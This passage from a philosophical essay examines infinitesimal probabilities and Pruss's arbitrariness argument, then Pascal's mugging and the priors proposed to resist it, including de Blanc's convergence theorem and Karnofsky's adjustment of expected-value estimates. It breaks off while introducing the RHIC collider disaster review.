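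Easwaran also shows why a calculation is unlikely to supply the missing number. The probability that every toss lands heads is smaller than any positive real number, because it is at most 1/2ⁿ for every ordinary n. If the tosses continue beyond all the ordinary numbers up to some infinite N, heads on all of them includes heads on all the ordinary ones, so the original event should have a probability of at least 1/2ᴺ. But for any infinitesimal, some infinite N makes 1/2ᴺ larger than it, so every infinitesimal is too small to be the probability, while every positive real number is too large. The reasoning fails because the event is defined by the set of ordinary natural numbers, and the rules carried over from the real numbers do not apply to that set inside the hyperreal system.

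His most general argument concerns the physical basis of belief, and it has four premises:

1. An agent's credences depend on the physical facts, so some function takes a complete physical description of the world and returns her credence in each proposition.
2. This function is not so complex that the standard axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice, leave its existence undecided. (The axiom of choice allows a selection from infinitely many sets at once without any rule for making it.)
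3. Real numbers are enough to describe every physical quantity.
4. Those axioms do leave undecided whether any function turns real numbers into hyperreals that are not real.

It follows that no one has an infinitesimal credence in an ordinary proposition, one we can state without mentioning hyperreals. Easwaran adds that rationality can't require a physical agent to have a particular infinitesimal credence. If he is right, no fact about a person could make her degree of belief 1/H rather than 20/H.

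Easwaran grants that the first and third premises are open to dispute, but he argues that anyone who rejects them needs reasons from physics or the philosophy of mind, not just a liking for regularity. Infinitesimals also depend less on the axiom of choice than they once seemed to. Bottazzi and Katz describe a theory, due to Karel Hrbacek and Katz, in which infinitesimals can be identified among the real numbers by adding the word "standard" to the language of set theory. The theory supports regular probabilities without the full axiom of choice, which weakens the argument from complexity. But an agent would still need something in her brain or surroundings to tie her belief to one nonstandard number rather than another, and no one has suggested what it could be.

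### Multiplying every infinitesimal part by k

Alexander Pruss's argument needs no premises about brains. Suppose that we accept regularity, fix a hyperreal system and find a probability P with all the features we want. Pruss (2018), in *arbitrariness and infinitesimals*, shows how to replace P with a rival. Every probability in a hyperreal system is the sum of a real number, called its standard part, and a remainder that is zero or infinitesimal and may be negative. Write s for the first and i for the second, and choose any real number k above zero. The rival is

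Q(A) = s(P(A)) + k × i(P(A)).

For the infinite lottery, with an ultrafilter that counts the even places and k = 20, the two compare as follows.

| Event | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket 7 wins | 1/H | 20/H |
| Ticket 7 or ticket 8 wins | 2/H | 40/H |
| An even-numbered ticket wins | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Some ticket other than 7 wins | 1 − 1/H | 1 − 20/H |
| Some ticket wins | 1 | 1 |

Q's probabilities still add correctly. When two events can't both happen, their standard parts and their infinitesimal parts under P add separately, so multiplying every infinitesimal part by k preserves additivity. In the table, the probabilities of 20/H for ticket 7 and 1 − 20/H for the rest add up to 1.

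Q also ranks events in the same order as P. If the probabilities of two events have different standard parts, an infinitesimal adjustment is too small to change their order. If the standard parts are the same, the event with the smaller infinitesimal part still has the smaller one after multiplication by k. Events that are equally probable under P remain so under Q, so Q respects every symmetry that P respects.

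Pruss proves that P and Q also agree about every sum of probabilities weighted by real numbers. When utilities are real, an expected value is such a sum, so an agent who uses P and an agent who uses Q make the same choices. He concludes that it is hard to see how the choice between P and Q could be non-arbitrary.

P and Q can give different expected values when the utilities are infinite. If ticket 7 has a prize of H, its expected value is 1/H × H = 1 under P and k/H × H = k under Q. At a price of 10 units, an agent with P refuses the ticket, while an agent with Q and k = 20 buys it. Bottazzi and Katz (2020) point out in *Internality, Transfer, and Infinitesimal Modeling of Infinite Processes* that the construction also works if k is any positive finite hyperreal. So k may be 1/H, which makes the ticket's expected value infinitesimal instead of 1. The gamble's value depends entirely on k,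 and evidence would have to act on the same constraints that leave k open.

Evidence about the draw doesn't help fix k. Suppose a report has a probability of 1/100 and is certain to appear if ticket 7 will win. Hearing it raises the ticket's probability from 1/H to 100/H under P, and from 20/H to 2,000/H under Q, so the probability under Q is still twenty times as large. Suppose instead that the agent learns that the winner is among the first ten tickets. The probability of ticket 7 then becomes exactly 1/10 under both P and Q, and an infinite prize has infinite expected value under either.

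She also could not treat k as an unknown and test it by holding the draw. Whichever ticket won, that result would be twenty times as probable under k = 20 as under k = 1. Because she would know before the draw that the result would favour k = 20, the draw could not test the value of k.

Requiring independent draws to stay independent might seem to remove the freedom to choose k. In two independent draws, ticket 7 should win both with probability 1/H × 1/H, or 1/H². Q multiplies this by k, giving k/H². But Q also gives ticket 7 a probability of k/H in each draw, and the product of those is k²/H². Q therefore breaks independence unless k is 1, a possibility Pruss noted.

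His second theorem closes this gap with an automorphism, a rearrangement of the hyperreals that leaves every real number in place and preserves addition and multiplication. Applying it to every value of P gives another rival with the same ordering of events. Because the rearrangement preserves multiplication, independent draws remain independent.

### Is the choice really arbitrary?

In *Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018) defend a general theory that combines regularity with what they call perfect additivity. Perfect additivity means the probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its members, even when the set has infinitely many. Ordinary probability is not perfectly additive for a dartboard, where every point has probability 0 and the whole board has probability 1.

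Their last axiom explains what such a sum is. For any finite group of outcomes, an event has a conditional probability, given that the actual outcome lies in the group. The event's overall probability must be a kind of limit of these conditional probabilities as the groups grow to take in all the outcomes. This is a principled way to extend finite probability, and it gives a meaning to infinite sums of infinitesimals, which had been said to make no sense. But the axiom requires only that some suitable limit exist, and there are many. Pruss's second theorem applies to probabilities that satisfy this axiom.

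Benci and colleagues also consider using a whole family of probability functions instead of one. Pruss allows that this may avoid his objection, but it would do so by giving up a single answer. If the family contains a Q for every positive real k, the value of the ticket that pays H can be arbitrarily small or arbitrarily large depending on which Q is used, so the family doesn't determine whether the ticket is worth buying at a price of 10.

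Bottazzi and Katz go further and deny that the probabilities are arbitrary. Their reply depends on a distinction between internal and external objects in a hyperreal system. Internal objects are those that obey Robinson's transfer principle. Some internal sets, called hyperfinite, have an infinite hyperreal whole number of members but still obey the rules for finite sets.

Suppose that the lottery has exactly H tickets in this sense, each with probability 1/H. By transfer, the probabilities of all H tickets sum to 1. Pruss's rival assigns each ticket k/H, so the sum is k, although the probability that some ticket wins is still 1. Unless k is 1, this violates a rule that holds for every finite lottery. Bottazzi and Katz show that the rivals in Pruss's second theorem are also external unless they leave every probability unchanged. They conclude that once the hyperfinite set of outcomes is fixed,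 only one internal probability function gives every outcome the same probability.

Bottazzi and Katz illustrate this with two spinners that Pruss had used to argue against infinitesimals. The first is a pointer that stops at a random angle. The second works the same way, but its angle is then doubled. Both give final angles that are uniform over the circle, but each final angle on the second can come from two stopping points, so its infinitesimal probability seems to be twice as large as on the first. Bottazzi and Katz reply by restricting the angles to a grid. If the final angles are whole degrees, the second pointer must be able to stop at half degrees, since stopping at 3.5 gives 7. It then has 720 possible stops, each with probability 1/720, and two of them lead to each final angle. Each final angle therefore has probability 1/360, as on the first spinner. The two spinners also agree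 when the grid is infinitely fine.

This reply refutes the claim that all of Pruss's rivals are equally good, since a mathematician working with hyperreals has a clear reason to prefer P to Q. But the answer depends on the size of the grid, which the evidence doesn't settle. A lottery with 2H tickets gives each ticket a probability of 1/(2H), which is just as internal and even-handed as 1/H.

Further conditions on the grid can still allow very different infinitesimal probabilities. Bottazzi and Katz show that m! equally spaced points are enough to keep the spinner's probabilities unchanged under every rotation by a rational fraction of the circle. Here m is an infinite whole number and m! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to m. But (m + 1)! points would work equally well, and they make the probability of a single point smaller by a factor of m + 1, which is infinite. A bet on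 one point that is worth 1 unit on the first grid is worth an infinitesimal on the second, and both grids are consistent with the transfer principle.

In their 2025 paper, Bottazzi and Katz prove that the usual conditions on a fair spinner do not determine a unique infinitesimal model. They add that real-valued models are not unique either, because length, the standard measure of probability on the circle, can be extended in more than one way to sets too irregular to have a length. They don't consider this a defect, because different models can be useful for different purposes.

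That view is reasonable for a mathematician modelling a spinner, but for someone deciding whether to buy the ticket, the disagreement among infinitesimal models matters much more than the disagreement among extensions of length. The extensions agree on the probability of every arc and give every point probability zero. They differ only over sets that no one would bet on, whereas the infinitesimal models differ over the probability of each single outcome.

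### Could betting preferences supply the number?

Preferences among bets with finite prizes can't fill the gap that evidence leaves, although decision theorists often infer a person's probabilities from the bets she would accept. Easwaran observes that money, and on his view utility too, comes only in real amounts. For a bet that pays a dollar if ticket 7 wins, every positive real price is too high, but she would gain by taking the bet for free. Her choices could reveal at most that her probability is below every positive real number.

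The finite price someone would pay for an infinitesimal chance at an infinite prize measures only the product of the probability and the prize, as with the man whose salvation ticket might be a fake. We can usually separate the two by pricing a gamble that offers the same prize at a known probability, such as that of a coin toss. That doesn't work here, because half of an infinite prize is still worth more than any finite sum. The known probability would have to be infinitesimal too, but the natural candidate, the probability that a ticket wins a fair infinite lottery, is itself in dispute.

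More preferences of the same kind would not help. Consider all gambles in which each probability has the form s + c/H and each prize is worth hH + r, where s, c, h and r are real numbers. One outcome of such a gamble contributes

(s + c/H)(hH + r) = shH + (sr + ch) + cr/H.

Now imagine a second agent who multiplies the infinitesimal part of every probability by k and divides the infinite part of every prize by k. For her, the same outcome contributes

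(s + kc/H)(hH/k + r) = shH/k + (sr + ch) + kcr/H.

To compare two gambles, we add up the contributions of their outcomes and compare the infinite terms first, then the finite terms if the infinite ones are equal, and the infinitesimal terms last. The finite terms are the same for both agents. The infinite and infinitesimal terms differ between the agents only by a positive factor, so both agents agree on which gamble has the larger term. They therefore rank all gambles of this kind in the same order. If k is 20, one agent gives ticket 7 a probability twenty times as large as the other does, but their choices between these gambles would not reveal the difference.

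Admittedly, the buyer needs only the product of the two numbers to decide about the ticket, and a settled price gives her that. It also commits her to other prices. If she values a prize of H on ticket 7 at 10 units, she should value the same prize on ticket 7 or ticket 8 at 20 units, and a report that multiplies the probability of ticket 7 by 100 should raise her price for it to 1,000. She can therefore use infinitesimal probabilities to check her choices for consistency. But she can't use them to find the first price, and someone who doesn't yet know whether the ticket is worth 10 units has no settled preference to start from.

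Comparisons among the infinitesimal possibilities are easier to support. Given that either ticket 7 or ticket 8 wins, each has a probability of 1/2, whatever k is. Popper functions represent such facts in ordinary real numbers by taking conditional probability as basic. Brickhill and Horsten (2018), in *Triangulating Non-Archimedean Probability*, prove that every regular, perfectly additive infinitesimal probability has a Popper function infinitely close to it, and vice versa. The Popper function may carry less information, however, and Easwaran notes that two hyperreal probabilities with the same Popper function can lead to different decisions. A doubter could use a Popper function to judge one god twice as probable as another and, if their rewards were equal, wager for the first, but she could not use it to work out how much of her finite life to give up for either.

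## Does a promise become less probable as fast as it becomes larger?

Finite numbers avoid these difficulties because they always have a definite product. But people usually trust a larger promise less, so the probability is a function p(V) of the promised value V. Whether a vast promise is worth a small sacrifice then depends on whether p(V) × V shrinks, stays level or grows as V increases.

### Pascal's mugging

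The standard example is Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back double the next day, then ten times as much. Pascal thinks there may be a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the tenfold return. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, which at that probability would double Pascal's money in expectation. Pascal still refuses, because he thinks the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

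The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension, and asks instead how probable it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however generous. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger names the reward only after hearing this answer. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10¹⁶ happy days would break even. The mugger offers 10¹⁸, which makes the expected reward 100 happy days, or 100 times the value of the wallet. Pascal sets no upper limit on value and counts two happy days as exactly twice as good as one, so he hands over the wallet.

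Pascal loses his wallet because he assigns the same probability to every possible promise, which lets the mugger choose V afterwards. In Hiller and Hasan's sequel, *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), Pascal refuses to quote any odds before he hears the reward. He compares the mugger's method to a contest to name the higher number, which the second player always wins. When the mugger asks for a rule instead of a number, Pascal suggests that the probability of receiving x days of bliss is 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)). The expected reward is then x/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)) days, which rises with x but never reaches a millionth of a day, so no promise is large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile.

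Other rules give other results. The table shows the expected reward, in days, for four of them.

| Probability p(V) | V = 10¹⁰ | V = 10²⁰ | V = 10⁴⁰ | As V increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶, whatever the promise | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10³⁴ | grows |
| 10⁻⁶/√V | 0.1 | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | grows |
| 10⁻⁶/V | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | stays level |
| 10⁻⁶/V² | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ | 10⁻⁴⁶ | shrinks |

Someone who follows the second rule becomes more sceptical as the promises get larger. She refuses to give up a day for a promise of 10¹⁰ days, but she gives one up for a promise of 10²⁰. To be safe from every mugger, she has to lower her probability at least as fast as the promise grows.

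### Short names for vast numbers

Bostrom credits the name of the problem to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher. In Yudkowsky's original version, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, in which 3 is raised to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on. The number in the threat has one more arrow and is far larger.

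Yudkowsky chose such a number because of how a common formal version of Occam's razor assigns probabilities. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, the complexity of a hypothesis is the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the hypothesis's prior, its probability before considering the evidence, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. But the prior doesn't depend on how much time or memory the program needs to run, and a short program can produce an enormous number.

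A later essay, *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013), works through some smaller cases. If the stranger offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives, Occam's razor may be enough to justify refusing. A full description of a being who runs our world as a simulation, including the laws of physics in his own world and his reasons for making the offer, plausibly takes more than 332 bits. Its prior probability would then be below 2⁻³³², or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so the expected number of lives saved would be less than one. If he offers to save a googolplex lives (10 to the power of a googol), justifying refusal in the same way would require a description about a googol bits long. But the description doesn't need to be that long, because a googolplex can be specified in a few words.

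Suppose the story takes 1,000 bits to describe and the number takes another 100. The prior is then 2⁻¹¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³³¹. Multiplying a googolplex by this prior removes about 331 of its googol zeros.

Most numbers of that size have no short description. A typical number with n binary digits takes about n bits to specify, so its probability is roughly 1/2ⁿ, or about one divided by the number itself, and p(V) × V stays roughly constant. The product grows for exceptions that have short names, such as a googolplex. Limiting the total probability of all possible promises to 1 doesn't prevent this growth. The probabilities could be 1/2 for a promise of 10, 1/4 for 10¹⁰, 1/8 for 10 to the power of 10¹⁰, and so on. These add up to 1, but the expected rewards grow without limit.

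Bostrom's 10¹⁸ days are too few to show that a promise can grow faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky would put the probability that a random stranger is a lord of the Matrix below 1 in 10¹⁸, and he thinks a reward must involve at least two exponentiations, as a googolplex does, to outgrow the penalty from a simplicity prior. He also objects to calling any high-stakes charitable appeal "Pascal's mugging". The visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so he thinks ordinary hypotheses about it shouldn't cause the problem.

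### de Blanc's theorem

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves a general result about such priors. It represents an agent's unknown environment as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new one.

The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, the agent considers every computable function (one that some program can calculate) that fits her data. She gives each a probability no lower than some positive number that a program could calculate from the function's place in a list of all programs. The usual simplicity priors meet this condition. Second, her utility is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least that of some unbounded computable function. It follows that the sum defining the expected utility of the new input doesn't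 converge.

The proof uses a sequence that grows too fast for any program to calculate. Let B(j) be the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the new input. B(j) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many values of j. De Blanc then constructs hypotheses that fit all the data so far but give the new input a positive or negative utility of magnitude at least B(j). Because the probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable lower bound, one divided by the probability has a computable upper bound, which B(j) exceeds infinitely often. So infinitely many hypotheses each contribute at least 1, or at most −1, to the sum, and it cannot converge.

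If utility is bounded, the sum always converges. So for computable utility functions, expected utility exists under this kind of prior exactly when utility is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result from single inputs to policies for acting in an environment over time. If utility is unbounded in both directions, no policy has a defined expected utility.

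This is worse than having to pay the mugger, since the agent can't calculate the value of keeping the wallet either. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Tactics against antipascal mugging* observes that paying is at least a valid, if unpopular, solution, whereas an agent can't use a divergent sum to choose what to do.

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The simplest is to bound the utility function, which means denying that value keeps growing with the number of happy days or lives. Another is to leave some computable environments out of the prior. A third is to use a utility function that no program can calculate. For example, if the utility of an experience equaled its Kolmogorov complexity, utility would have no upper limit but its expectation would be finite, because an environment that produces a complex experience must itself be complex and therefore improbable.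 Few people value complexity in that way, but the example shows that the problem arises from short programs that produce very valuable outcomes.

De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption in the second paper is that utility depends only on the agent's perceptions. This is like caring about how one perceives one's family rather than about the family itself. Without the assumption, the proof no longer works, but expected utility still might not exist.

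### Choosing a prior that falls faster

An agent who wants to keep both unbounded utility and expected value has to change the probabilities. The rule that keeps each promise worth a millionth of a day isn't enough when she has to add up many possible promises. Hiller and Hasan's mugger exploits this by introducing his Boss, who claims that whenever the mugger would have offered x days, 2ˣ others like him will silently promise the same. Pascal has guessed that the chance of an offer of x days is 1/2ˣ. The 2ˣ promisers cancel that factor, so every large value of x contributes about a millionth of a day. There is no largest x, so the total is infinite. Giving the Boss's story only one chance in 10¹⁸ of being true doesn't help, because an infinite total divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite.

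Pascal can save his wallet by replacing x with 2ˣ in the denominator of his rule, which makes the total tiny. But the mugger asks what reason he has for the new rule, apart from wanting to keep his wallet, and Pascal admits he has none.

In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky considers a correction that penalises hypotheses whose programs take a lot of time or memory to run. This would make the threat to simulate 3↑↑↑↑3 people too improbable to act on. It would also make it more probable that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since that takes less computation than real galaxies. Yudkowsky calls the correction a hack that solves the problem, and asks whether it is true.

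The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason for doubting the mugger. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. *Pascal's Muggle* makes this precise by assuming that no more than ten people's decisions settle any given outcome, and no more than ten such decisions settle any one person's fate. If there are N people whose fates someone can decide, a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of being able to decide the fate of all N. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Because the probability falls as fast as N grows, the expected number of lives saved no longer depends on how many the mugger promises.

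### Can the penalty make evidence powerless?

Yudkowsky's own objection is that this prior seems to prevent anyone from ever learning that they can do so much good. He imagines that the stranger, when refused, opens a fiery hole in the sky that the whole neighbourhood can see. The person who refused still won't pay. She would need about a googol bits of evidence to raise a probability of one in a googolplex to even odds, and no human experience contains that much. The chance that her neurons had spontaneously rearranged themselves to fake the experience would always be higher than one in a googolplex.

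The objection also applies without magic. A few days later in the story, a colleague finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. They also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Humans alive now could prevent this by destroying themselves, so if the equations were true, we would have enormous leverage. Under the penalty, we would have to reject the equations however well they fitted the data.

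For smaller numbers, the penalty is much easier to overcome. Yudkowsky supposes that the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, whose existence depends on the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of our being in that position at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and he estimates that the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. Hanson's penalty therefore gives us no reason to reject ordinary astronomy.

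Even for a googolplex lives, evidence can change what an agent should do without changing what she believes. Suppose the prior probability that the stranger will save N lives is 1/N, and the hole in the sky is a million times more likely to appear if he is honest than if he is not. Once the hole appears, the probability rises to about 1,000,000/N. If N is a googolplex, that is still negligible, but the expected number of lives saved has risen from one to a million. The result is the same for any other vast number. The agent should act as if a million lives were at stake while remaining almost certain that the stranger is lying. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind odd, and it is, but it answers the objection that the evidence makes no difference to her decision.

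The calculation also reveals a weakness in the penalty. Before the stranger has offered any evidence, the expected result of paying him five dollars is one life saved, which is an excellent bargain. Hanson's argument keeps the product of the probability and the number of lives constant, but too high to justify refusing. A complexity penalty lowers it. If the story about the Matrix takes 100 bits to specify, the expected number of lives saved falls to about 10⁻³⁰, and the stranger needs something like 100 bits of evidence before his offer is worth considering. Yudkowsky favours a prior with both penalties because he can't find a better candidate.

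The combination still doesn't address some muggings. Hanson's argument counts people, but Bostrom's mugger offers all 10¹⁸ happy days to one man. One could extend the argument to count days, since only a few of the days in such a long life could be the one on which the rest depend. But the commenter in *Tactics against antipascal mugging* raises a case in which the mugger threatens to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3. Counting people or days doesn't help here, because there is only one victim and the suffering need not last long.

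### An equal and opposite mugger

One can also reply to the mugger without disputing the probability, by considering what might happen if Pascal keeps his wallet. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a stranger points out that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 10¹⁸ days of bliss for refusing to pay. If this is exactly as probable as the mugger's keeping his promise, the two possibilities cancel and only the loss of the wallet is left to consider, so Pascal should keep it. The argument resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, but these rewards are finite, so subtracting one from the other gives zero rather than an undefined result.

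Hiller and Hasan allow Pascal to ignore a remote possibility only when there is an equally probable and equally valuable one on the other side of the choice. He still counts the slight risk that driving his car will make climate change worse, because that risk is larger if he drives than if he doesn't. They think the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention to the possibilities on one side only. Matching possibilities in this way can work even when the total on each side diverges, because the agent adds up differences that are all zero instead of subtracting one infinite total from another.

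Yudkowsky had already considered cancellation in *Pascal's Mugging* and objected that if the probabilities don't cancel exactly, the remaining difference will dominate the decision. In Bostrom's version, each side is worth 100 expected days and the wallet is worth one day, so the two probabilities must agree to within 1%. If the mugger promised 10³⁰ days at the same probability of 10⁻¹⁶, the probabilities would have to agree to within one part in 10¹⁴, and for a googolplex days no estimate could be precise enough.

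They might differ, and either of two arguments would show this if it is right. A reader who commented on Yudkowsky's post thought the threat deserved some weight because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan argue in the other direction that someone with unlimited powers would have little need for a wallet, so the demand for one is evidence that the mugger has no such powers.

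They answer that Pascal only needs to lack a reason to value one side more than the other, even if the true probabilities differ. They concede that if the totals are unequal, perhaps he should accept. This seems to me a good account of why the mugger's speech doesn't move us, but it rests on a judgement about ignorance rather than a measurement showing that the two probabilities are equal.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

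In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, starts instead from the unreliability of the estimate. Someone who compares many charities by rough estimates and picks the highest will often pick one whose estimate is too high, a problem decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) counts Karnofsky's method among the solutions philanthropists had already proposed, although he didn't mention the curse directly.

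The method combines the estimate with a prior for how much good actions usually do. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and variance s². An estimate puts the value of some action at X, with an error whose standard deviation is kX, so larger estimates are proportionally less precise. Bayes' theorem gives an average of the two, weighted by one over the variance of each. The prior has a weight of 1/s² and the estimate has a weight of 1/(k²X²). Since the prior's mean is 0, the adjusted value is

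X × (1/k²X²) / (1/s² + 1/k²X²) = s²X / (s² + k²X²).

With s and k both equal to 1, this is X/(1 + X²). An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. The adjusted value is highest when X = s/k and then falls almost in proportion to 1/X, so a larger promise beyond that point makes the offer worse. If the unit is a happy day, Bostrom's mugging has an estimated value of about 100 before the adjustment and about 0.01 after it, so Pascal should keep his wallet.

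This result depends heavily on the assumption about errors. If the error has a fixed standard deviation of 1 however large the estimate is, the adjusted value is X/2, which grows without limit. If the standard deviation is √X, the adjusted value is X/(1 + X), which approaches 1. Karnofsky's adjusted value shrinks as the estimate becomes large because he assumes that the error grows as fast as the estimate.

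The essay *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Karnofsky also allows a log-normal prior, under which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. Suppose errors are multiplicative, so that an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten whether it is 100 or 10¹⁸. If the prior has a median of 1 and the same spread as the error, an estimate of X gives an adjusted distribution with a median of √X. An estimate of 10¹⁸ is therefore reduced to 10⁹, which is not nearly enough of a reduction to justify keeping the wallet.

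### What a heavy tail changes

The shape of the prior matters too. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that an action is worth more than 1,000 is less than one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A heavy-tailed prior gives extreme values much more probability, enough for them to dominate the average. The Cauchy distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve near the centre, but the chance of exceeding a large value v falls only in proportion to 1/v. The next table applies Karnofsky's assumption about errors, with k = 1, to a standard normal prior and to a Cauchy prior centred on 0 with a scale of 1.

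| Estimate X | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

Both priors reduce an estimate of 1 by about half. At 1,000, the adjusted value is nearly a thousand times higher under the Cauchy prior, where it no longer falls as the estimate rises. A still heavier tail reverses Karnofsky's result. If the chance of exceeding v falls in proportion to 1/√v, the adjusted value eventually grows in proportion to √X, so a mugger who multiplies his promise by 100 makes the offer about ten times as good. In general, when the chance of exceeding v falls in proportion to 1/vᵃ, the adjusted value grows if the probability falls more slowly than the promise grows (a below 1), levels off if it falls at the same rate (a equal to 1) and shrinks if it falls faster (a above 1).

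A normal prior can also give too little weight to good evidence. Suppose a careful measurement puts the value of an action at 1,000, with a standard error of 1. The normal prior gives an adjusted value of 500, which is 500 standard errors below the measurement. Most people would conclude that the prior was wrong. With the Cauchy prior, the adjusted value is almost exactly 1,000. The heavier tail therefore makes an agent more responsive to good evidence, but also more exposed to large claims with little evidence behind them.

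Karnofsky doesn't rely entirely on the formula. According to *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates*, a reader's summary of the post, he thinks the proper adjustment is usually too difficult to formalise and advises against basing donations entirely on explicit calculations. His more modest conclusion, that one should prefer well-grounded estimates to shaky ones, still holds if the prior changes. But it doesn't establish how strong that preference should be when the shaky estimate is 10¹⁸ times as large.

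### Learned from evidence or built into the prior?

Karnofsky presents his prior as something a person can learn from "life experience". The Effective Altruism Forum essay questions whether everyday decisions can justify such confidence about a sorcerer from another dimension, and raises the concern that the same reasoning would make people too sceptical of rare, extreme events. The doubt is justified. Suppose someone remembers the results of 10,000 decisions, all of them consistent with a normal distribution. If the distribution also had a heavy tail with a total probability of one in a billion, the chance that her decisions would include even one result from the tail would be about one in 100,000. Her record is therefore almost equally probable with or without the tail, but the tail could easily determine the expected value of the mugger's offer.

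The essay therefore proposes to start from scepticism about vast effects, before looking at any evidence. It admits that this looks like motivated reasoning, since it adjusts beliefs about the world to avoid an unwelcome decision, but argues that Occam's razor is in the same position. If every sequence of 100 coin tosses is equally probable at the start, then even after 99 heads the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half. To learn anything about the next toss from the first 99, we must start by treating some sequences as more probable than others, and we can't justify that choice from experience without circularity.

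The comparison does show that a prior isn't flawed just because it contains an assumption, since nobody can reason without one. But it gives much less support to any particular assumption. A commenter on the essay objects that we could also learn from experience with a prior that favours simple hypotheses but makes an exception for one strange hypothesis. If usefulness is the only argument for Occam's razor, it hardly favours the razor over such close variants. The essay's author has no good reply. The same problem affects the penalty for large promises, since priors that fall as 1/V and as 1/V² would both let an agent learn about everyday matters.

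Hanson's penalty has the strongest case for being more than a convenient assumption, because the limit on how many people can decide the fate of N others follows from counting and doesn't depend on the mugger problem. But to turn that limit into a probability, the agent must treat herself as a random draw from everyone who might exist, an assumption she hasn't learned from evidence either. She also needs a simplicity prior before she can refuse, as the bargain at five dollars shows.

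Evidence can establish how trust should fall as promises grow, over the range of promises that people actually keep and break. Beyond that range, the answer depends on the prior. Two people might agree about every promise up to a billion happy days, and give a promise of exactly that size a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. For each further tenfold increase in the promise, one of them divides the probability by 10 and the other divides it by √10, or about 3. If a stranger promises 10⁴⁰ happy days in return for a wallet, the first expects a millionth of a day and keeps her wallet, while the second expects about three billion days and hands his over. Nobody has a record of such promises to show which of them is right.

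## How small a probability of catastrophe can evidence establish?

There is more evidence about catastrophes than about vast promises, since nobody has a record of which vast promises were kept and which were broken. An estimate of a very small risk can rest on how often the event has happened, on a model of what would cause it, or on the judgement of informed people. A record of past trials can't show that a risk is much smaller than one divided by the number of trials. A model can yield a probability as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, but that figure is correct only if the model is. Informed people can name any number, and it is hard to tell whether someone who says "one in a million" should have said "one in a billion".

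### What a clean record can show

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials and has never happened. The chance of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher, the record would have been less than 5% likely, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound on p. A thousand safe flights therefore bound the risk per flight at about 0.3%, and a bound of one in a billion requires three billion safe flights.

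Homo sapiens has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction from natural causes has been constant, the rule puts it below about one in 67,000 a year. The bound is much weaker for new technologies. If a new machine has run safely for thirty years, the rule only puts its yearly risk below about 10%.

A run of n trials without a disaster does not guarantee that the next n will also be free of disasters. If the probability of disaster in each trial, p, is exactly 3/n, the next n trials have a 95% chance of including at least one.

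### Borrowing trials from cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, was built to smash gold nuclei together at energies that no earlier machine had reached with such heavy particles. Before it started, some people feared that it might destroy the Earth. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three ways this could happen. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the matter around it. It might cause empty space to fall into a state of lower energy, and this "vacuum decay" would spread at the speed of light. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter.

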